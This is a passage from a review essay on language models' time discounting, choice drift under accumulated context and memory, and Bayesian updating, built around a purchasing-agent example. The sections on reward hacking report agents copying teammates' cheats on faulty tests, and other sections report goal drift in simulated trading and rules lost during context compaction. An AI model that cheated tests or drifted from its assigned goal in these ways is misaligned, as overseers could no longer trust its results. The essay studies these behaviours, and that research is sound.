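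*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) builds the top row into the model that it fits to language models' choices. The simulated planner assumes that it will pick the best action in every later round, and noise affects only the present choice. Whether real language models plan this way is an open question. They may ignore their own noise, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network gets no direct information about how random its answers will be. It could still learn this from a log of its own erratic orders. About 440 trials would give a researcher an 80% chance of telling 43% from 50%, provided that the order of the two menus was balanced.

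### Discount factors from sequences of decisions

Abels and colleagues estimated a discount factor from games in which a language model and a scripted partner shared costs or resources for one to five rounds. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In one game, players contributed tokens to avoid a possible collective loss. A model that contributes little might place little weight on its partner's payoff, discount later rounds heavily, or plan only for the present round. The last two explanations can predict the same behavior, because an agent with a discount factor of zero behaves exactly like one that plans a single step ahead.

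To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the stakes and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game, and estimated all the parameters together. The fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning. So the AI models' choices depart from optimal planning, but discounting is only one of several departures that the fitted model allows.

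*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a job search to measure discounting. The language model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. The worker has a fixed chance of dying each day and, after accepting an offer, earns that wage for life. Suppose the benefit is $20 and the offers are $90 or $100 a day, with equal chance. Accepting $90 is worth 90/(1 − β), where β combines the daily discount factor with the chance of survival. Waiting one more day and then accepting either offer is worth 20 + β × 95/(1 − β). The two are equal when β is about 0.93, so a worker who turns down $90 must have a higher β.

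The method works only if the worker rejects every offer below the benefit and has a single cutoff above which it accepts. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and found that choices in the job search were less consistently rationalizable than choices about dividing money. The preferences inferred from the job search were also more fragile. The standard prompt told the worker to maximise lifetime income, which gave it no reason to discount future income except the risk of death. A model that accepted too early may simply have miscalculated the value of waiting.

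### Money now or more money later

Most estimates come from simpler questions. Researchers have put these to language models since at least 2024, when *LLM economicus?* measured time discounting among other biases. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a daily discount rate k, where a sum D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth $72 to them. The language models' rates were three to eight times lower, so the same $100 was worth between $88 and $95.

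*EconEvals* (2025), in a version updated with data up to January 2026, covers 16 models. Each chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the answers. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Overall | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
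|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Across all 16, the overall rate ran from 3.8% to 11.4%. The rates from the Kirby questionnaire are far higher, equal to roughly 60% to 160% a year in simple interest. The two studies used different models, sums and delays, so it's hard to say what caused the gap, but language models clearly don't have a single discount rate that applies across tasks.

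An interest rate of 5% probably doesn't measure impatience either. A user who can earn 5% on savings is better off with $100 now than $102 in a year, even if they don't discount the future. A model that accounts for this in its advice will look slightly impatient.

Beliefs about the payment can also affect a model's choice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once took $100 now over $105 in a month, and its explanation cited the risk that the payer would default, the risk that the user would forget to claim the money, and the nuisance of waiting. At a one-month delay, a 0.4% chance of never being paid has the same effect as an annual interest rate of 5%.

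### Exponential or hyperbolic?

A constant discount factor δ in the Bellman equation gives exponential discounting, in which a delay of t periods multiplies utility by δᵗ. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, compare this with two alternatives. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies utility by 1/(1 + αt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential except for one extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. They prove that the amount of choice data needed to learn any of these rules grows only logarithmically with the number of periods, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle with language models.

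The form matters because a hyperbolic agent can reverse its choices without learning anything. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the classic choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. If α is 0.2 per day, $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3 and $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 92, so the agent takes the $100. An exponential agent would choose the same way both times. If a purchasing agent discounts hyperbolically, an observer who compares an order planned in March with the order placed in June could mistake the effect of a nearer delivery date for a change in taste.

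Mazeika and colleagues found evidence of hyperbolic discounting. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after various delays, and found the later sum that each model valued as much as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers. As model size increased, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

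The results from *EconEvals* are more mixed. Hyperbolic discounting implies that the annual rate falls as the delay grows. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate does fall, but GPT-5's is nearly flat, as exponential discounting requires, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's is highest at five years. The rate was highest at one month in only nine of the 16 models, and tied for highest in one more. A falling rate may also have a simpler explanation. As *EconEvals* mentions, the model could be allowing for the cost of switching to a later payment. A fixed cost of $1 would add about 12 percentage points to the annual rate at one month and 0.2 at five years.

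Models may also imitate descriptions of human behavior in their training data. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose the 20 cents when the earlier amount fell to 16. When asked why it had switched, it answered that its choice reflected a common pattern and named hyperbolic discounting. This shows that the model could give the textbook explanation, but it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the choice.

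### Prompts and versions

*EconEvals* tested a small change to the prompt by telling six models that the user had one of 36 names. The names had no significant effect on the implied interest rates, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation. The question was in English, so the results don't show whether a model would have the same rate in another language.

Instructions about time have much more influence. When *EconEvals* specified the user's interest rate, 15 models followed it in at least 94% of choices on average. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses this influence to set how patient bargaining agents are, by writing a discount factor into their prompts. It distinguishes this assigned patience from the real patience of the company the agent represents, because a company may negotiate better through an agent whose discount factor differs from its own. The choices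 of a purchasing agent with such a prompt would reveal the discount factor someone had picked for it.

Reasoning can also change the result, but not in a consistent direction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that writing out a chain of reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favour the present more and an 8-billion-parameter model favour it less. They also found that adding a suitable vector to the smaller model's internal activations raised its odds of favouring long-term over short-term answers to about 3.4 times their original value.

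Some models' choices between earlier and later payments may have little to do with time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B still picked the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the prompt. Among 30 models, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that for most of its models, including several that reason before answering, the probability of waiting didn't change as expected with the size of the premium and the length of the delay. Researchers can still fit a discount rate to such choices, but it won't predict much.

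A new model version can change the discount rate more than any of the names did. The rate more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and fell from 11.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% in Claude 4 Sonnet. Upgrading the model behind a company's purchasing agent could therefore make the agent more or less willing to wait, even if its notes and order history stay the same.

These differences between versions are not evidence that a deployed system's discounting changes with experience. *EconEvals* repeated separate questions, and Abels and colleagues began every game with an empty context and fitted one discount factor to all its rounds. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave changes over several turns of a conversation to future work. An experiment on the effect of experience would also have to measure the system's beliefs, because a purchasing agent that has seen several promised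 refunds fail to arrive has good reason to prefer money now, even if its discount factor hasn't changed.

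## Do choices shift as context and memory accumulate?

Researchers test whether experience changes a model's choices by comparing copies with identical weights but different histories. In 2025 and 2026 they used debates, books, simulated trading and team projects as the experiences, and most found that the copies chose differently afterwards. The interpretation depends on whether the choices had consequences, whether any long or repetitive input would have had the same effect, and whether the difference lasted into a new session.

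### Before and after a debate or a book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested a model's position on a question before and after giving it something else to do. They measured its stated belief by having it pick one of two opposing statements. They measured its behaviour by having it choose an action or a software tool in an invented task, and GPT-5-mini judged which side that choice favoured. For example, a question about veganism could become a task of choosing a restaurant. The behaviour scores are closer to revealed preferences than the statements are, but the tools were synthetic, so no choice had a real effect.

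Between the two questions, the model did one of four tasks. In the debate task, it argued against another model. In the persuasion task, another model spent ten rounds trying to change its mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, it read up to 80,000 words of political writing. In the research task, it researched a political topic and wrote a report. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

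| Model | Debate | Persuasion (facts) | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7, 40.6 | 72.7, 43.3 | 13.5, 10.1 | 1.7, 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9, 40.0 | 27.2, 37.8 | 18.4, 17.8 | 10.6, 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4, 23.9 | 37.8, 25.0 | 12.2, 9.1 | 10.1, 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4, 17.8 | 24.4, 19.4 | 6.7, 15.6 | 5.3, 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0, 25.6 | 9.5, 23.6 |
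| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2, 23.3 | 10.8, 24.7 |

Reading and research moved the models less than debate and persuasion did, but the questions also differed. The debate and persuasion tests used moral dilemmas and requests that one model accepted and another refused, while the reading and research tests used political survey questions.

Stated beliefs and behaviour also changed at different speeds. When Geng and colleagues varied the number of persuasion rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while changes in behaviour kept growing. Someone who checked a model's opinions after a few rounds could underestimate how differently it would later act.

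The main results lack a comparison group that was simply asked the same question twice. This matters for the smaller figures, because a model that picks one side 90% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time, even if it has learned nothing. Of the 24 figures for reading and research, 18 are below that rate. The direction of the changes is better evidence. GPT-5's stated views moved a net 7.2 points to the right after conservative texts and 1.4 points to the left after progressive texts. The texts seem to have had some effect, but many of the individual changes cancelled out, as random ones would.

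Noise is a poor explanation for the shifts in GPT-5's answers after debate and persuasion, because a model that answered by coin toss would change only half its answers. But the size of those shifts depends partly on the partner. Claude often refused the risky requests and tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific information in the texts caused the changes. On a small set of texts and questions, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and 83% to 90% after reading them with those sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than the relevant facts. However, Grok 4 also changed 77% to 90% of its answers when it read only the relevant sentences, so either the framing or the facts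 may be enough.

The researchers measured every shift immediately and left how long the shifts last to future work. All six models date from 2025, and the experiments on newer models use different tasks. One track of *BeliefShift* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models can distinguish evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure. A simple before-and-after design can't separate the two.

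### Length and repetition

A purchasing agent that reads a log of ten orders from one supplier might pick that supplier again just because the log is repetitive. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested for this kind of effect in 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged the same items in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split, depending on the condition.

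On average, the earlier verdicts moved the next one about five percentage points towards the majority. (Temkit's printed formula gives the score the opposite sign, but the text consistently describes conformity.) Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. Even the balanced history made "no" more likely, so some of the movement came from having any history at all. The shift was about twice as large for items on which a model's answers already varied in new conversations.

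The effect is small and had no consequences beyond the verdict. It almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about the 7% of answers that Temkit's software couldn't classify. If it applies to the purchasing agent, it would matter mainly when X and Y are nearly equal in value.

A conversation meant to change a model's views shifts them more than a neutral conversation of the same length. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Llama 3.1 8B play a person based on a real survey respondent. Over 30 turns, a second copy tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. In the control conversations, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the first copy reported how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for it.

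The commitments grew under influence and stayed comparatively flat in the controls. The effect was stronger when the influencer targeted a belief the persona already considered important. It also spread to a related belief but hardly changed an unrelated one, so the model wasn't simply giving higher numbers to every question. But the commitments were hypothetical, and the model was small and dates from 2024. The questionnaires were also given during the conversation, so they can't show whether the change would last after it ended.

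Most of the measures rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly reports that departures from a user's instructions settled at a stable level over many turns, and that reminders of the goal lowered that level. The behaviour scores of Geng and colleagues, however, were still rising after several rounds.

### Trading towards an assigned goal

Choices have more structure when an agent has to deal with their results later in a simulation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, set each model the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. No stock served both goals. The agent's holdings carried over from one quarter to the next, so its trades affected its later position.

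In one test, Arike and colleagues gave the agent emails and news articles that urged it to pursue a goal that competed with its assigned one. They measured goal drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, the share fell by 51 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell much less when the prompt told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions.

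In another test, the agent first had to make money and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held.

Context length alone explained little of this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token that filled the same amount of context, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. They then kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its past actions with meaningless text. The more of this text an agent had in its context, the more it drifted, which suggests that it was imitating its own past actions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so imitation is only the most likely cause.

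A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Despite the pressure, none of them drifted in 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

Many newer models copied the behavior of a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini trade badly for 30 quarters, then had each newer model take over with that record in its context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further from the assigned goal. Reasoning models were less affected, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often identified the goal correctly but failed to pursue it effectively. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered fully, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across all the trading experiments.

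An agent's own record can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, the GPT models and the Gemini models switched to the new goal.

Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to its goal when the prompt did not explicitly say that the budget included stocks already held, but it succeeded with a clearer prompt. The effect of inheriting another model's record also differed between the stock market and a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients.

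These experiments changed only the text in the context window, so they don't show drift in a model that starts with an empty context. But they show a risk when a company replaces the model behind a purchasing agent. If the old order log stays in the new model's input, the new model may continue the old buying pattern.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents can also pick up a habit from others working beside them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could submit correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating. Each agent submitted actual code, which software labelled accepted or rejected, but the submission had no effect outside the experiment.

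When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's last submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could be selection, since teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead others to cheat too. Vaid dealt with this by planting records that contained zero, one or three accepted cheats. The table shows how often agents cheated in each case.

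| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example therefore accounted for most of the effect. Luna started at 44%, far above 7%, because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they read that sentence and had no teammates' work to look at, while 4 of 68 cheated without the sentence.

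Merely having a record to read had a much smaller effect. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. First, agents may take the word "accepted" as permission. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Second, the record shows agents a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown those cheats cheated anyway. An agent could learn that cheating is allowed, or how to do it, without preferring it more than before.

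Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, so it had noticed the problem and wasn't just failing to copy the solution. This result may not hold for other Claude models or in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In each network one agent always cheated, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem,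 so behaviour that spreads through a network on one task may not appear on another.

### Notes that outlast the session

Vaid also tested whether the habit survived the end of a session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

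Attitudes after repetitive work may carry over better. Imas's *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment from early 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 3,680 sessions, each agent summarised a technical document as one of four workers. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and gave them clear feedback, but rejected adequate work from the rest through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied the agents' pay, the manager's tone and whether low performers might be shut down. The agents then answered a survey about politics.

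Agents that had done repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, though the shift was only about 2% to 5% on a scale from 1 to 7. Their pay and how the manager treated them made no big difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not.

In a smaller follow-up, the agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. On average, copies that read notes from the repetitive condition showed the same shift in attitudes, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions.

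The agents expressed these attitudes in a survey, and their answers had no consequences. The repetitive sessions were also several rounds longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frustrating work from that of a longer conversation. A better control would give agents the same number of rounds with useful feedback. Some agents also wrote as though they knew they were in an experiment, which could have affected their answers.

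*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that memory can change what agents do. The researchers gave eight models notes about a user's private life, then a professional task that required choosing a tool's settings, such as merging a large product catalogue. In one scenario, a note that the user skims novels made a quick check of the catalogue more likely than a thorough one. The tools were synthetic, but in real use a poor setting could lose or expose data.

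When the notes described a preference for speed, low cost or risk, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, depending on the model. The range was 5% to 12% with neutral notes of similar length and detail, so the content of the notes mattered, not just their presence.

These figures are for worst cases, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and repeatedly revised them to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Because some notes also used words that resembled the names of the settings, Dabas and colleagues moved notes to other scenarios without this overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

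The effect also persisted when three common memory systems selected what to store from a conversation and what to retrieve later. These systems often stored a preference as a general instruction, without its context. For example, a manager might tell the purchasing agent that she always books the cheapest flight for her holidays. If the stored note says only that she picks the cheapest option, the agent may buy from X even when a late part would stop the production line. Its beliefs about the suppliers would not have changed, but it may have started to care more about price, or it may have a new and mistaken view of what the manager wants.

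### Memory that rewrites itself

Summaries can also change an agent's choices by leaving things out. When a long task fills the context window, many systems replace the history with a summary, a process called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that the summary is a new text that can alter what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how often agents lose instructions when their context is compacted into a summary. Agents received three rules against cheating at the start of a programming task. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints, but they lost instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to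 build. A purchasing agent's summary might keep "buy one part a week" and lose "never order from Z without approval". If the agent then bought from Z, its orders would seem to show a new preference when the agent had only lost a rule.

Repeatedly rewriting a model's memory can make it worse at tasks it could already do. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated updating caused the decline.

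Zhang and colleagues also let agents manage their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. These experiments measured success on puzzles, not preferences. But one fault they identified was that lessons lost the conditions under which they apply, which resembles the way memory systems turned private preferences into general instructions.

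The same problem appears when agents brief their successors. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in chains of eight agents, where each agent left a note for the next. All six models lost information, and a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent was after four turns. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before it. Agents that could also read the original record recovered most of what had been lost. For the purchasing agent, this means keeping the individual delivery reports and writing each new summary from them, not from the previous summary.

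## Do language models update as a gradual learner would?

Gradual learners and other agents can both choose differently after new experience, so a changed choice doesn't tell us whether an agent is a gradual learner. But the gradual-learner model restricts how far each piece of evidence may move an agent's beliefs. Those beliefs must have the martingale property, which means that someone who knows only the agent's current belief can't predict whether the next one will be higher or lower on average. The effects of independent pieces of evidence must also add up in log-odds.

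The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with a 50% belief that X is the better supplier and gets reports that are each right 80% of the time. A good report on X is four times as likely if X is better than if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds by 4. Five independent good reports raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

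### Two kinds of evidence discounting

A learner might instead count n reports as √n reports. Five reports would then count as about 2.24, raising the odds to about 22 to 1 and the belief to only 96%.

Exponential forgetting can produce the same 96%. Here, each new report shrinks the weight of all the older ones by a fixed proportion. If old evidence keeps 58% of its weight each time, five good reports have the force of 2.22 fresh ones. The two learners behave differently when the reports conflict or when there are many more of them:

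| Learner | Five good reports | One bad, then four good | Four good, then one bad | 100 good reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| Square root | 96% | 87% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| Forgetting | 96% | 94% | 58% | 96% |

The square-root learner is slow, but it ignores the order of the evidence and eventually becomes certain. The forgetful learner never becomes certain, because it loses old evidence as fast as it gains new evidence. Forgetting is sensible if suppliers change over time, but not if the agent is learning about something fixed.

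Both kinds of discounting break the martingale property. After one good report, all three learners are 80% confident, and the chance that the next report is also good is 68%. The Bayesian's next belief averages 80%, the square-root learner's 76% and the forgetful learner's 73%. An outsider can therefore predict that the last two will, on average, lose confidence.

### Martingale tests on language models

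Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by giving models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of random outcomes and having them continue it. A model learns nothing new from its own continuation, so its average prediction over many continuations should stay the same.

After 50 outcomes of a biased coin, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for the next 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 outcomes, more models fell outside that range. When the outcomes were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but one model clearly failed.

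A long run can fail simply because the model has more chances to go off track. If the chance is 1% at each step, it rises to 22% within 25 steps and 63% within 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues mostly used short runs and made their checks robust to outliers, and the failures on short runs are better evidence than those on long ones. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) adds that later draws can legitimately differ from earlier ones as the context grows. This is true of any single run, but the test compares averages over many runs.

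*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applied a similar test to ordinary question answering. The models' predictions drifted over the first few generated answers and then largely settled. The paper suggests that a few answers provide too little information to settle the prediction, and proposes including some answers in the prompt from the start. Falck and colleagues' lists already held at least 50 observations, which may be why the short coin runs mostly passed. Fine-tuning may also help. Andrews cites a 2026 experiment in which Kim and colleagues reduced martingale violations by training a model for self-consistency.

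He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models entrench their first opinion as they reason. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is 0.1, a question that starts at 80% rises by 5 points per step relative to one that starts at 30%.

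The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Each model ran without a system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and with a prompt that told it to stick to its first opinion. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions about whether to accept academic papers, and 0.103 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum. Across all the experiments, telling the models to think critically hardly changed the average score (0.072, compared with 0.075 without a system prompt). On forecasting questions, setups with larger scores tended to be less accurate.

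Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores. If the judge puts an early belief too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall, which pushes M down. More seriously, a model might settle on its answer at once but write a cautious opening and a firm conclusion. The judge would then record growing confidence even though the model hadn't updated. The score also ignores the constant, so a model that raised every belief by five points at each step would score a perfect zero.

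He and colleagues note that they tested how models respond to their own reasoning, and that the pattern may reverse with outside evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models proposed batches of experiments and saw the results. Background information had improved their performance only a little, which could mean either that they clung to it and ignored the data or that they followed the data and ignored the background information. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs both from their reasoning and from the experiments they proposed. The estimates ruled out entrenchment, because the first results overwrote most of the prior belief, and later updates were better calibrated.

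A purchasing agent could easily show both faults. It might become confident in X through its own reasoning before any part has arrived, then abandon X after one late delivery.

### How belief grows with the number of examples

The square-root rule is a special case of a formula that researchers have fitted to language models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement. Each question came with the answer of a certain persona, such as a psychopath or someone who thinks life has no meaning. They then asked a new question and measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer.

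Their model treats each example as evidence about which persona to adopt, an approach they share with earlier work on Bayesian scaling laws. After N examples,

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. With α = 0, evidence adds up as Bayes' rule requires. With α = 1/2, it counts as the square root of its number.

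The probability first rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. If the persona's answer starts at 1% and γ is the logarithm of 4, as in the supplier reports, that answer becomes the more likely one after four examples without discounting and after 11 with the square-root rule. The full formula also has a term for steering the model by editing its internal activations. The formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, and did equally well on Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

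This is good evidence that choices shift along a regular curve as examples accumulate. It is weaker evidence about how the model discounts examples, because Bigelow and colleagues built the discount into the formula to match earlier findings, and every example in a persona prompt pointed the same way. The same curve would appear if each new example counted for less than the one before. Early examples would then count the most, which is the opposite of forgetting. Under that rule, a purchasing agent that got one bad report and then four good ones would end at 58%, while one that got the bad report last would end at 92%. Mixing a few contrary examples into the prompt at different positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

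*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared each change in Llama 3.1 70B's internal belief about its opponent's type with the change Bayes' rule required, across 800 repeated games. In early rounds the changes were about the right size. In later rounds they usually went in the right direction but were increasingly too small.

Some discounting is correct. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that multiplying the odds once per observation over-counts evidence when the observations depend on each other. If all five reports about X copy one delivery log, they count as one report, and the right belief is 80%, not 99.9%. A fair test of discounting must therefore make clear to the model that the reports are independent.

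### Coin flips and prior beliefs

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using coin flips. It showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each one. It then compared the probability the models gave "heads" with that of a Bayesian who starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After 75 heads in 100 flips, that Bayesian gives heads a probability of 76/102, or 74.5%.

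The models' estimates moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some models, especially small ones, gave different answers when they received the same flips in a single message.

Neither error is conclusive. A Bayesian who strongly expects coins to be fair would also stay near the middle. If its prior carries the weight of 100 earlier flips, half of them heads, it gives heads a probability of only 62.5% after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips. Overshooting is harder to justify this way, but the question may have caused it. The best prediction for the next flip of a coin that favours heads is always "heads", so a model that gives heads a probability near 100% may still have an accurate belief about the coin's bias. Asking for the bias as a number would distinguish the model's belief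 from its choice of answer. He and colleagues cite a more favourable 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that models with a biased prior could follow Bayes' rule given enough flips.

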